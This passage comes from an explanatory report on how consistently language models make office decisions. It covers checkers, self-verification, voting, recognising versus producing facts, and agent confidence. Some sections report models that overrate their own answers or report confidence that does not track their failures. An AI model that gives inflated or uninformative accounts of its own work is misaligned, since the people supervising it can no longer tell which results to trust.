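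Model size probably matters more when the model has to weigh competing considerations than when it has an explicit rule to apply. None of these studies tests this directly. The housing rankings come only from small models, the threshold study measures a different property, and the grading study repeated its tests on models with different designs and on different items. A proper test would run several sizes of one model family on the same files, with and without an explicit rule, and repeat each file many times.

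Even if explicit rules make models consistent, the benefit to an office may be modest, because ordinary software can compare a credit score with 680 or add up the points on a VI-SPDAT form and get the same result every time. A language model is most useful for decisions that can't be reduced to a number, such as whether a doctor's letter counts as evidence or whether a student has made substantial progress, but the models in these studies were least dependable on those decisions.

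## Recognising a correct answer and producing one

A model that gives different answers on different runs can still be useful if something can pick out the correct ones. The model itself might be able to do this, since checking an answer often seems easier than producing one. The newsletter article *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It* claims that the gap between the answers models can recognise as correct and those they reliably give widens as models get bigger. If that were true, large models would be good at checking answers even though they produced them inconsistently.

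"Knowing" can mean several things. A model may be able to state a rule, such as what counts as a conflict of interest. It may be able to judge a finished piece of work, such as a letter applying that rule to one employee. Or training may have given it the right goal, so that it tries to produce the right result even when it fails. A model can have any one of these without the others, and researchers test them in different ways.

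### Where the claim comes from

The article's claim comes from the artificial experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small models to walk downhill, and from their conclusion that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The article presents this claim as a finding about language models answering hard questions.

These models could only continue strings of digits, and were not asked to state the goal or judge another model's walk. The experiment therefore concerns what they had learned to aim at, and provides no evidence about whether a larger model is better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Even in this experiment, the gap widened only in relative terms, because the larger models' walks were both better aimed and less scattered.

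### Stating a rule and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples, and edit existing ones so that they did or did not fit.

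Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 28% of the examples, compared with 50% for guessing. (The published figure is 0.55 because the researchers rescaled it so that guessing scores 1.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they did not.

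The researchers also had models write examples and then judge them in a separate request. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted about 32% of its own examples, while the figure for OpenAI's o3-mini was under 2%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was also consistent, with contradictions on only 2%, but it failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

The study did not measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. After looking at examples of the failures, Mancoridis and colleagues thought that a person who understood the concept would not make them, which is weaker evidence than a human test. The seven models did not include large and small versions of the same design, so the study cannot show whether the problem grows or shrinks with size. It does give an office a reason not to test a model only by asking it to explain the office's rules.

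### How much a checker helps

Researchers call the difference between judging answers and producing them the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure it in *Mind the Gap* by having a model answer a question many times and a checker discard the answers it marks as wrong. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the full set.

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 27 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. So 66% of the accepted answers are correct, which is 36 percentage points higher than the share among all attempts.

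This measure depends on the model being inconsistent. Model A from the earlier example always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, so even a perfect checker would not improve its results. Model B, which has a 60% chance of solving each task, would gain a great deal from one. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that the checker is poor or that the model doesn't produce any better answers for it to select.

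Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. A model that rises from 90% to 92% has a relative gap of 0.20, because it gained 2 of the 10 available points. One that rises from 40% to 45% has a relative gap of only 0.08.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families each produced 128 answers to every mathematics problem in the test, then checked their own work. When the models reasoned about an answer and scored it out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and more of it usually means a larger model, more training text, or both. The absolute gap did not show this trend. For example, with a different checking method, filtering raised accuracy by 5.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and by 2.4 points for the 72-billion-parameter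 version.

This comes closest to supporting the popular claim, but a larger relative gap means that checking removes a larger share of the remaining errors, not that larger models produce correct answers less consistently.

Song and colleagues report that very small models mostly could not improve their answers by checking them, although their table of the best settings includes a gain of 3.4 points for a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The gains also depended on the task. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where a person can check a solution in seconds, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 was correct on 8.8% of its attempts and gained 17 points from filtering, while the three smaller versions gained almost nothing. No version gained as much as 1 point on trivia questions.

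Song and colleagues also trained models on answers the models had generated and accepted themselves, then repeated the process. The gains almost disappeared after two or three rounds. A single attempt became more likely to succeed, but the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many attempts fell. The researchers suspect that the models had rejected some correct but unusual answers and settled on wrong ones. A model trained this way could become more consistent partly because it stops producing correct answers that a better checker could have picked out.

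### Mistakes that look right

A checker's success also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems, then had each model check the solutions from all 15. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each had an agreed answer, which the checkers did not see.

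The checkers accepted most correct solutions, and slightly more when a stronger model had written them. But they were much less likely to reject a wrong solution from a stronger model. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models that wrote the solutions on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference did not arise simply because the stronger models failed on different problems.

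They found that weaker models more often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that point, which makes the result look sound. A benefits letter could have the same flaw if its writer misread one date and then applied every rule correctly to the wrong period.

The next table shows what this could mean for an office. The 32% and 83% are the shares of wrong solutions that Qwen2.5 72B accepted from the two models, and the other inputs are invented.

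| Attempts that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 32% | 74% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 82% |

The checker adds 24 points to the weaker model's accuracy but only 2 to the stronger model's. In the second row, more than half of the answers the checker rejects are correct. The office still gets better answers from the stronger model, but a checker that worked well before an upgrade may not work as well afterwards.

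Using a stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the checkers' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%, and on hard reasoning problems it was below 50%. One reason is that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which is no easier than answering it. When Zhou and colleagues examined correct solutions that checkers had rejected on hard problems, they found a mistake in the checker's own working in 39% of cases.

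Good checking can sometimes replace a larger model. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problems are much shorter than a case file. The same decline in error detection did appear, though, in tests with reasoning models and a 235-billion-parameter checker.

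### Facts a model can confirm but not recall

Some office questions require only a fact, such as the current rate of an allowance. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how a model comes to recognise a fact before it can supply it. They invented 150 facts, for instance that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then trained eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on ten rewordings of each fact.

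In every model family, the models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could produce them. This gap closed with more training, usually faster in the larger version, though it never closed for the smallest Phi-4 model. When the models were trained further on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the invented ones but still recognised many of them, and the larger versions retained more.

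The researchers also changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they often confirmed both the old and the new. If a rule such as an income limit changes, a model might tell one claimant the new limit and assure another who mentions the old limit that it still applies. Repeating the open question would not reveal the problem, because the model would give the same answer every time.

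Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on facts that many websites repeat. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a score, one of them was right, and they asked the model about both answers, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

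Those figures overstate the gap, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a correct basketball score. GPT-5.4's average of 84% on the yes-or-no questions is 68% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which is still above the 50% figure.

Contrary to the popular claim, the gap between recognising a correct answer and producing one was wider in the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 than in the larger ones. Asking the models to reason for longer did not close it. The smaller versions are distilled, meaning they were trained with the help of a larger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. But together with the evidence from the invented facts, it suggests that the gap between recognising and producing facts narrows as models get larger.

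This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that checking hardly helps with trivia, but the two studies tested different kinds of checking. Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer and asked the model to confirm it, while Song and colleagues had the model filter its own attempts. Being able to recognise the correct answer doesn't help if it never appears among those attempts. An office could supply likely answers from its own records, but then it could often look up the answer directly.

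### Should a model check its own work?

When a model checks its own answer, the errors most likely to survive are the ones it makes every time. If an error is random, the same model has a good chance of disagreeing with it on a second look. The newsletter article gets this backwards when it advises readers never to use the same tool to produce an answer and to check it, on the grounds that a tool whose variance caused an error will not catch it on review.

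Song and colleagues' mathematics results also count against an absolute rule, since medium and large models improved their answers by checking them. But when asked to score their own answers out of ten, every model gave a 10 more often than any other score. Combining checks helped. For the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, the best single method added 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed all three methods added 3.7.

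A checker from another developer avoids only some shared habits. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered more than 90% of the share-price questions correctly, but Davidson and colleagues found that the two models failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. An office that treated agreement between them as independent confirmation would be too confident.

### Voting and averaging

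An office without a good checker can run a question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each run on a yes-or-no question has a 0.70 chance of being right. The majority answer from five runs then has a 0.84 chance of being right, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three (0.309), four (0.360) or five (0.168) runs are right.

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of five is right | Two single runs agree | Two majority decisions agree |
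|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 58% | 73% |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 52% | 57% |

Voting makes the decisions more consistent in both rows, but more accurate only in the first. In the second row, the model is usually wrong, so voting makes wrong answers more common. A checker that accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would still raise accuracy there from 40% to 75%, because it selects answers by their content rather than their frequency.

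An office can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. Suppose the model is always right on half of the office's questions and right 40% of the time on each of the others. Its average is 70%, but taking the majority of five answers to each question would lower it to 66%. The office has to look at repeated results on individual cases with known answers. In the contract tests described earlier, voting changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in either direction, largely because many wrong labels were the same in every run.

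Averaging probabilities has a similar limit. In the o4-mini test by Hägele and colleagues described earlier, it reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. If a model's error were half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to about 3% of its original size but leave slightly more than half of the total error. The method also needs a fixed list of options. An office could average the probabilities that 32 runs gave to "grant" and "refuse", but it couldn't average 32 legal memos this way.

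### Whether agents can tell when they have failed

Running a long task many times is expensive, so it would help if an agent could indicate after one run whether it had succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents in their study of customer-service and research tasks to rate their confidence when they finished, then compared every successful run with every failed one. Discrimination is the share of these pairs in which the agent was more confident about the successful run, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

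Newer models generally discriminated better on τ-bench. Discrimination did not clearly improve on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Discrimination and calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate) were both slightly worse on GAIA's harder questions.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination, the ability to report higher confidence on successes than on failures, is more useful for deciding which work to check. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet a supervisor can't tell from its reports which tasks it failed.

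Rabanser and colleagues do not explain why the two benchmarks differ. The GAIA results would fit the finding that stronger models' mistakes are less obvious, but τ-bench shows the opposite trend. An airline agent has the company's policy and the customer's booking in front of it, which may make its own errors easier to notice, though the researchers did not test this. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, and the best agents failed few of them, which left few failures to compare with the successes.

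Even good discrimination may not help an office choose between several runs of one case. The measure pools different tasks, so an agent can score well by being less confident about hard tasks, even if it gives the same confidence to a right and a wrong attempt at the same refund request. Testing this would require comparing only successes and failures on the same task. Faulty answer keys are another problem, because an agent that correctly follows the policy looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Measured predictability improved for almost all agents when the researchers left out the faulty τ-bench tasks.

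### When there is no agreed answer

All these measures need an answer key, even if the checker never sees it. Competent people may disagree about what the key should contain for split court decisions, or for a student's claim to have made "substantial progress". Davidson and colleagues discuss a related case they call an aesthetic gap, where models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to write as well. There is no objective way to measure whether that preference is right.

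A checker can still make such decisions more consistent. Suppose a model grants an ambiguous claim in 14 of 20 runs, and a checker accepts 90% of the decisions to grant and 20% of the decisions to refuse. About 91% of the accepted decisions are then grants, compared with 70% before. The calculation is the same kind as in the earlier example, but there the checker removed errors, whereas here it only tends to accept grants. A checker with the opposite tendency could have made most of the accepted decisions refusals.

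A checker is more useful on the parts of a contested decision that have right answers. It can test whether a cited regulation exists, whether the dates match the file, whether the letter deals with each of the claimant's arguments, and whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given. But in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's court cases, a legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them. A checker looking for faulty reasoning would probably have passed both answers in a pair, so an office would still need a person, or a rule settled in advance, to decide between them.
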